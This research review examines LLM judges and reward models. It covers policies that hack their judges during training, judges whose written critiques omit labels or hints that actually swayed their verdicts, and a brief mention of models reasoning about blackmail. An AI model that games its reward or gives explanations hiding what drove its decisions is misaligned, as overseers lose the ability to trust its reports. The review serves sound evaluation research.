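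| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14B | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| Verdict-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium-length critiques | 86.0 | In between |
| Reasoning, 8B, very short critiques | 79.9 | Worse than with medium-length critiques |
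| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low by the end |

A judge's agreement on fixed data poorly predicted what happened when policies were trained against it. Giving the verdict-only judge rubrics that the reference judge had written for each prompt raised its agreement slightly above that of the best reasoning judge, but policies still hacked it.

The judge in the last row reasons before scoring but was not trained on the reference judge's reasoning. It agreed with the reference judge as closely as the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet policies hacked it much as they hacked the verdict-only judges, so reasoning before the verdict was not enough to prevent hacking. Judge size also mattered, since policies hacked even the standard reasoning judge at 1.7 billion parameters, though less severely than the verdict-only judge of the same size.

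### A reference judge that gives only a verdict

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for creative writing. They made their reference judge by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, with readers' votes as the labels. The judge picks the better story without giving reasons, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

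The reference judge then labelled nearly 22,000 pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Verdict-only judges learned from the labels by supervised fine-tuning, and reasoning judges learned by GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. DPO used the pair unless the two verdicts contradicted each other. Raychev and colleagues saved sample stories every ten steps and calculated Elo ratings from the reference judge's comparisons.

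The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on fixed story pairs at every size. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 83.2%, up from 60.0% before training. But the verdict-only judges worked better as sources of rewards in seven of eight settings. The table compares the highest ratings that the policies reached.

| Policy | Judge | Verdict-only lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
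|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

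Policies trained against reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at about step 130, perhaps because a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

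Extra training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. After 250 steps of GRPO, one judge was right on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs. After 300 steps, its accuracy had risen to 82.3%, but the policy trained against it was worse.

The mathematics of DPO helps to explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the log-probability of the better story minus that of the worse one, measured relative to the starting policy. A correct verdict gives the usual DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of these losses differ by

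∇loss(wrong) − ∇loss(correct) = β∇Δ

The effect of a mistake depends on which pair the judge gets wrong, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. The pairs also change as the policy learns. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

They are also cautious about the main result because the reference judge is a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may favour policies trained with judges of the same kind. They suggest that on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges might fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. Two verdict-only Qwen3 judges could then agree for reasons unrelated to the stories' quality.

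As a check, a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the policies' highest-rated stories. It chose the story from the policy trained against the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%. The interval includes 50%, so the check was inconclusive. The model also belongs to the same family and, like the verdict-only judge, gave only verdicts.

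The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method. A high rating doesn't guarantee good writing either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained against the verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

### Whether the training method explains the conflict

Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without a reference judge's reasoning to imitate. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies also hacked judges trained this way. The two studies' results may therefore both show that a judge trained only on outcomes can reason its way to correct verdicts on familiar data and still be easy to hack.

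*R-Align* (2026) provides some support. It compares Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, the Reward Reasoning Model that Guo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. The two judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. When each supplied rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy, the rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. These tests don't depend on a reference judge from the same experiment. But the two judges also differ in size and starting model, so the collapse may have another cause.

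The training method can explain why the reasoning judges did poorly in the story experiment, but not why the verdict-only judges did well there, even though policies hacked such judges in the other study.

How closely each judge imitates the reference judge may explain the results better. In both studies, the most successful judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce everything the reference judge wrote, which was reasoning and scores in one study and only verdicts in the other. If this explanation is right, both studies measure how well a small judge copies a particular reference judge, and neither shows which kind of judge leads to better answers. Grading both sets of policies with both kinds of reference judge, and with human readers, would test this explanation.

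Differences in tasks and training could also matter. Raychev and colleagues' main results cover about 460 steps of online DPO on stories, while the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' experiments came after at least 700 steps of GRPO on general requests. DPO and GRPO steps are not equivalent, but a longer DPO run might have changed the ranking.

### Policies trained with scalar reward models

Neither study's main comparison includes a Bradley-Terry model, so neither shows whether a critique-writing judge is harder to hack than the usual scalar reward model. The few experiments that train policies with both kinds give mixed results. In *RRC*, for example, Wang and colleagues found that a critique-writing judge's clear lead on benchmarks mostly disappeared in policy training.

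Training against the judges in *Think-RM* produced larger gains. Hong and colleagues trained a scalar model and several critique-writing judges on the same preference pairs, then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval2. The adjusted rate corrects for language model judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

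| Reward model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 31.1% | 24.5% |
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 33.1% | 27.5% |
| Short critiques, four votes | 41.1% | 31.7% |
| Long reasoning, one output | 47.2% | 31.6% |

After adjusting for answer length, the policies trained against the two judges both beat the scalar model's policy by about four points. The long-reasoning judge's policy had a larger lead in the raw figures because its answers were 23% longer than those of the scalar model's policy.

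The four-point gain may come from the judges comparing the policy's answers with one another, whereas the scalar model scored each answer separately. The short-critique judge was hardly more accurate than the scalar model on RM-Bench, scoring 68.6% with 16 votes against 68.3%. Converting the scalar model's scores into wins and losses would show how much of the gain comes from pairwise comparison.

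*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pairwise critique-writing judge trained a better policy than a scalar reward model, even though the judge was less accurate. The scalar model learned from 200,000 preference pairs, and the judge learned from about 10,000 writing pairs, mostly in Chinese. On two sets of writing comparisons, the scalar model was right 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, and the judge was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time.

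They then trained Qwen3-32B-Base with each reward model. A separate reward model, trained on human judgments of answers to the test prompts, gave the policy trained with the critique-writing judge an average score of 3.84 and the policy trained with the scalar model 2.83. The scalar model's policy began to produce largely unreadable text early in training. It also wrote much longer justifications of its own work, averaging 417 units of length per answer compared with 58 for the other policy. Yet WritingBench, a public benchmark, rated the scalar model's policy higher, at 8.87 against 8.29, so the benchmark was evidently open to hacking too.

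The difference was much smaller when training started from a model already fine-tuned for writing. When people compared 166 pairs of answers, the policy trained with the judge won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily arise by chance.

The training algorithms also differed. The scalar model supplied rewards for GRPO, while the judge supplied them for a variant that picks one of the policy's own answers at random as a temporary reference. Each of the other answers gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. An answer that exploits a flaw in the judge therefore earns no more than any other winner, which may limit reward hacking with any kind of reward model.

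For math, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer without writing about it, were substantially more robust than generative ones, both on fixed data and during reinforcement learning. The paper also finds that model-based verifiers can be more accurate than hand-written rules on fixed data but easier to hack. This is evidence against the idea that writing generally protects a judge from being hacked, though it isn't a direct test of Bradley-Terry models, because math verifiers usually learn from right-or-wrong labels.

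### Small changes to the input

A reward model can also fail when the input changes in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten kinds of change. Five alter the prompt, such as adding typing errors or a random web link. The other five alter the answers, such as replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

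The test measures how much each change lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, computed from the difference between the two answers' scores. The effect size is

effect = average drop in confidence / standard deviation of the drops

If confidence falls by 0.03 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect is 0.3. A negative effect means confidence rose. To check whether a drop could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues randomly flip the signs of the individual differences many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

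The models include 21 scalar reward models and three general chat models prompted to explain their reasons before picking an answer. The table gives results for chat questions, with effects averaged within each group. "Affected" means the drop in confidence was statistically significant.

| Change | Scalar models affected | Average effect, scalar | Judges affected | Average effect, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
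| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 of 21 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 | −0.09 |
| Random web link after the prompt | 12 of 21 | 0.21 | 1 of 3 | 0.08 |
| Answers in Markdown format | 6 of 21 | 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 0.19 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 17 of 21 | 0.28 | 2 of 3 | 0.05 |
| Answers in another language | 18 of 21 | 0.43 | 3 of 3 | 0.20 |

Confidence fell for most scalar models when the answers used synonyms or another language, and for about half after a meaningless change to the prompt. The judges were less affected than the scalar models in four of the five rows, but more affected when the answers changed to Markdown.

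High benchmark accuracy did not prevent these failures. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest scalar model in the earlier comparisons, had effects of 0.27 for typing errors, 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. The version built on Qwen3-8B is less accurate on RM-Bench, but none of the five changes to the prompt significantly lowered its confidence.

The comparison between the two kinds of model is weak. Two of the three judges have at least 70 billion parameters, while most of the scalar models have about 8 billion, and none of the judges was trained specifically for judging. Confidence after a written explanation also tends to be close to 0 or 1. If a judge's verdict flips between samples, the drops vary more, which makes the effect size smaller even though the judge is less reliable.

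A reward model's sensitivity to such changes can carry over to the policy trained with it. Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low sensitivity and five with high, and used each to train two policies from the same Llama-3-8B model, one on ordinary prompts and answers and the other on altered ones. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This comparison measures how much the changes harmed training with each reward model, but not which reward model produced the best policy overall.

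Developers can train a reward model to be less sensitive to minor changes in its input. *reWordBench* (2025) found that such changes could push leading reward models well below chance accuracy, and trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This also made them more robust to other kinds of change. Outputs selected by these reward models, or written by models trained with them, won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs obtained using a standard reward model.

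## Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

A developer can measure a judge's accuracy, cost and resistance to hacking without reading its critiques. People who do read them naturally take a critique as the explanation of the verdict that follows it, an assumption that combines three claims. The first is that the reasons are true, as when a critique of the cable-subscription problem works out that the bundle costs $16. The second is that they match the reasons a person would give. The third is that they are faithful, meaning that they produced the verdict.

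A critique can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and in one pair only the longer answer is correct. The judge could write a true critique that any expert would agree with, even though it picked the answer for its length.

Most studies measure how closely a judge's critique matches the reasons people give. The HelpSteer3 preference data includes annotators' written explanations, so a language model can compare them with the critique. Faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasons explain the verdict, is harder to test because it requires changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes too.

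### Matching the reasons that people give

Wang, Liu and colleagues, who built RationaleRM, call their measure rationale consistency. GPT-5 first splits each annotator's explanation into separate, specific reasons and drops general remarks. The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict. Another language model then gives each pairing of a human reason i with a judge's reason j a score s from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). Each reason can count only once, so one vague remark can't match several human reasons. For a single pair of answers, the measure is

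consistency = (highest possible total of s over one-to-one pairings) / (number of human reasons)

and a judge's overall score is the average over all pairs.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotator preferred answer B and gave four reasons. Three are faults in answer A, which never names the product, uses hashtags and breaks the limit (its first slogan has 119 characters, or 95 without the hashtags). The fourth is a fault in answer B, which leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

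OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B. The smaller o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that describes the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but gave none of the four human reasons. The larger o3 gave three of them: the missing name, the broken limit and the missing idea.

The example also shows that rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons match the annotator's, and does not directly measure whether they are true or faithful. B's heading does mention the limit, but o3-mini repeated the heading instead of counting. The annotator's fourth reason counts against the winner, so a judge gets credit for matching a point that cannot explain its verdict.

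The best of the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate. It is hard to say how bad 0.4 is without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would give. The test also limits judges to a fixed number of reasons, so with a limit of five, even a perfect list would score at most 0.71 on a pair with seven human reasons.

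The ranking of models looks more dependable than the scores. Matching with DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly the same results. The models also ranked in a similar order on 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

### Matching as a stand-in for truth

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the source of the earlier figures on right verdicts with flawed critiques, also measures how well critiques match human reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose this measure after labelling 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and testing automatic ways to reproduce the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 73% of the labels when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 92% when asked to compare the critique's main points with the annotator's. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

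Language models therefore seem poor at checking a critique without a human critique to compare it with, and agreement with human reasons is a reasonable proxy for correctness. The sample is small, but the gap for GPT-5 mini is 18 of the 49 critiques.

Sun, Bai and colleagues object that a valid critique can differ from the annotator's, and a similar one can cite false evidence. Their method, described earlier, uses language models to check whether a critique's claims are correct. This is closer to testing truth, but it relies on the kind of direct checking that did badly on the 49 critiques.

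Guessing could account for many of the right verdicts with flawed critiques. Suppose a judge has sound reasons for 39% of its verdicts and guesses the rest. Half the guesses will be right, so its accuracy will be about 70%, and 44% of its right verdicts will be guesses, which happens to equal the earlier figure for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On a math problem with 100 plausible answers, guessing at the same rate would produce only about 1.5% of the right answers.

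A flawed critique doesn't prove that the verdict was a guess, because the judge model may have identified the better answer in a way the critique doesn't describe. The critique would then be an unfaithful account of a sound verdict.

### What training does to the reasons

Outcome-only training made the match worse in experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. More reasons also concerned only style or were too vague to check.

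Wang, Liu and colleagues think the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The numbers would fit that explanation, but they would also fit the simpler one that training gives the judge no incentive to keep discussing the losing answer, since the reward is the same whether or not the critique discusses it.

Their remedy multiplies the usual reward for a right verdict by average precision, a second reward that is higher when matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons so far that match is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. Adding these shares and dividing by the annotator's four reasons gives an average precision of (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons were the matches instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 =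 0.16.

The table compares this with outcome-only training in an otherwise identical setup.

| Base model | RM-Bench, outcome-only | RM-Bench, with reasons | JudgeBench, outcome-only | JudgeBench, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Policies trained against the two larger judges also scored differently. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained against the outcome-only judge scored 62.0%, and the policy trained against the other judge scored 69.1%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, they scored 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

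The judge's reasons improved mainly on data similar to what it was trained on. Rationale consistency reached 0.37 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but only 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the untrained model's score. The judge probably learned, in large part, which faults HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the judge's reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. Evidently, a judge can learn to write the reasons people want without using them to reach its verdict.

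### EnGRICH

EnGRICH, Li and colleagues' method, gives a correct verdict a higher reward when the critique covers the key points that a helper model lists. It also uses pairs for which every sampled verdict is wrong, which normally give GRPO no training signal. For these pairs, the judge receives one of its failed critiques and a list of the points it missed or got wrong, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the failed one in the group.

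With Gemma3-12B as the base model, 17.1% of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Without the reward for key points, the figure was 25.8%, and without the second attempts it was 19.9%.

"Flawed" again means too little agreement with the annotator's main points. On a stricter measure that compares the critiques reason by reason, the same judge's agreement with the annotators was only 19.4 out of 100. The share of flawed critiques depends heavily on how strict the comparison is, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

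Li and colleagues also gave critiques to other language models, which used them to revise answers to math, code and general questions. EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than the other judges' critiques did. This is indirect evidence that its critiques are accurate, since a critique that invents faults is unlikely to help a model fix an answer.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each judge for 100 steps.

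| Judge supplying the rewards | IFEval | AlpacaEval2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, so no judge can inflate the score. The policy's score fell slightly with the outcome-only judge and rose with EnGRICH.

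In the same experiments, however, an earlier method that rewards critiques for resembling human ones did not reliably make verdicts more accurate. When Li and colleagues retrained judges with this method, developed by Wang, Wang and colleagues, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 66.3% with a Qwen model, compared with 65.9% for ordinary GRPO, and 67.2% with a Gemma model, compared with 67.4% for GRPO.

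### RightDiff

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the critique into fixed stages. The judge first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria and compares the answers on each criterion before giving a verdict. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

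A larger model writes the training examples one stage at a time. It sees only the prompt and the list of differences between the two answers when it writes the criteria, so it can't tailor them to an answer it already prefers. During reinforcement learning, the judge's reward for a correct verdict is multiplied by the share of reference reasons it recovers. The number of its claims that count is capped at the number of reference reasons. Without this cap, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

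These are the results on HelpSteer3 pairs for which the annotators agreed:

| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Reference reasons recovered | Right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then outcome-only training | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned, then full reward | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

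Outcome-only training raised accuracy by less than a point but doubled the share of correct verdicts that lacked matching reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues had found the same kind of decline in the match between reasons and verdicts with a different training recipe, so the effect is probably general.

The 4.6% in the last row is less impressive than it looks. One Qwen model wrote the reference reasons for this test and another wrote the reasons used in training, so the judge may partly have learned which points Qwen models tend to raise. The stages are also no longer separate after training. The judge writes all four in one pass with both answers in view, so it could pick a winner early and then choose differences that support it.

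### Changing the labels

Testing whether written reasons are faithful to a verdict requires an intervention, such as changing what the model is told. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was really better. The prompt said that one came from a language model and the other from an older summarising program. After the model gave its verdict, they told it that the labels were the wrong way round.

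With an ordinary prompt, the judges then changed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference (76 to 82%). A third procedure reduced the rate to 5 to 22%. The judge first writes notes with quotations from the texts, without giving a verdict, and then has to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes.

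Some of this stability comes from ties. Without labels, judges using locked notes called 82 to 94% of the pairs equal, and a judge that keeps calling a tie doesn't change its verdict. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the judges that considered the four criteria also called 71 to 84% of pairs equal without labels.

The high rates also need careful interpretation. False labels alone barely moved the ordinary judges' verdicts towards the side the labels favoured, and chatbots are known to give in when corrected, so many of the later changes may be a reaction to the correction rather than to the label itself. Tapwal and colleagues regard stability under such changes as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. They report no confidence intervals.

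Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, checked whether judges mention a label that sways them. They had six models compare 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. They labeled one text in each pair "old (1950)" and the other "new (2025)", then swapped the labels.

For stories, swapping the dates shifted the judges' choices by between 9 percentage points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 71 (Claude 3 Haiku). The reasons from four of the six models never mentioned the dates, and those from the other two did so at most 5% of the time. For factual questions, Gemma 3's reasons mentioned the dates 46% of the time and Qwen3's 57%, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

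The standard prompts in both papers ask the judge for its verdict first and its explanation second, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. The results show that explanations written after the verdict are untrustworthy. They are much weaker evidence about judges that write a critique first, because those judges' verdicts can depend on the critique.

### When a critique leaves something out

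Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning may omit an influence without being false, because it is a compressed account of a large computation. They tested general models on multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time.

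In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the hint, and in one setting it did so in 60%. When the answer changed, the model had been using its written reasoning even though that reasoning left out the hint.

With more samples, the models were also more likely to mention some hints at least once. The chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor's hint approached 90% for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. The models hardly ever mentioned hints hidden in metadata or formatting, however many samples they wrote.

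I don't find the 90% very reassuring. If only 13% of a model's critiques mention the hint, at least one in a set of 16 will mention it about 89% of the time. Someone who reads a single critique would still usually see no mention of the hint.

### Removing or editing the critique

If a critique had no effect on the verdict, removing it would change nothing. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 prompts with several versions of the instructions. One version asked for a verdict without reasoning and also dropped several other instructions. The share of prompts with a changed outcome was 28.2 percentage points higher for this version than for a rerun with unchanged instructions. The missing instructions could account for part of that difference.

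Rerunning the same default instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Any test that edits a critique and counts changed verdicts therefore needs to subtract the changes that would happen without the edit.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same network with and without reasoning on JudgeBench. In 307 of 700 verdicts, only one of the two modes was right. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the modes disagreed 44% of the time. The writing clearly affects the verdict, but this result doesn't show whether the stated reasons matter or only the extra computation.

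The verdict, at least, seems to follow the written reasons. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that when a judge reasons before its verdict, it has already chosen an answer in the reasoning, and the verdict repeats that choice. It remains unclear what led the judge to write "the second answer is better" in the first place.

The verdict depends partly on computation that the judge doesn't write down. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the internal activations of 41 judges as they ran. Edits in the middle layers could change the verdict well before the layer at which it became readable. By editing activations, they also located internal pathways that carry the preference for an answer's position or length. A critique that discusses only accuracy would not reveal such a pathway.

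Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a small classifier on the activations of 50 judges. On a benchmark where the more attractive answer is the worse one, the judges' own verdicts were right 45.6% of the time and the classifier was right 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so a fairer figure for the classifier is 68.6%, its score after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. The judges contained information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect, though Mukherjee and Sitaram note that finding information inside a model does not show that the model used it.

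A more direct test would be to edit one reason before the judge reaches its verdict. In the cable-subscription problem, a tester could change the bundle price in the critique from $16 to $8 and have the judge continue from there. If the verdict depends on the written calculation, the judge should accept the wrong saving of $42. If it still outputs "No" without correcting the price, something else is producing the verdict. None of these studies includes this test on a trained reward model.

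A critique may matter a good deal even if editing it by hand barely changes the verdict. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models that reason about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Hand-written edits to the reasoning had almost no effect on the decision, because the models often ignored or overwrote them. Replacing sentences with ones the same model had sampled in that context had far larger effects.

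### Whether critiques help people catch mistakes

Supporters of written critiques can accept these points and still argue that a person can audit an imperfect critique but has nothing to check when given only a score. Experiments on AI assistance give mixed support for this claim about readers.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers, although visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduce the effect.

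People also accept wrong answers given without explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two leading answers to difficult questions adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. A fair test of critiques therefore compares a verdict plus reasons with the verdict alone.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) makes that comparison with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

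| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The percentages imply that the language model was right on 60% of the questions. People who read its explanations therefore did better than the model alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. People who saw only its answers did worse than the model alone.

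The results probably differ from those for fact-checking because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A reader can't verify a claim about the world from a fluent paragraph alone. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly concludes that helping people tell right answers from wrong ones requires external information suited to the subject.

None of these experiments gave people a reward model's critique of two answers, so applying their results here takes some guesswork. I expect critiques to help most when readers can check a claim against the answers, such as a claim that one exceeds a character limit or gets a sum wrong, and least when the claim depends on outside facts. Hiding the verdict until readers have checked the reasons might also help.

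A scalar score can also be checked. A developer can reword an answer or add typing errors and see whether the score changes, as Zang and colleagues did with scalar reward models. Such tests reveal a model's tendencies across many answers, while a critique can reveal a mistake in a single answer if it is specific enough. Outcome-only training makes critiques less specific, replacing reasons that point to a particular error with remarks such as "the code has a logical error", which don't tell the reader where the error is.
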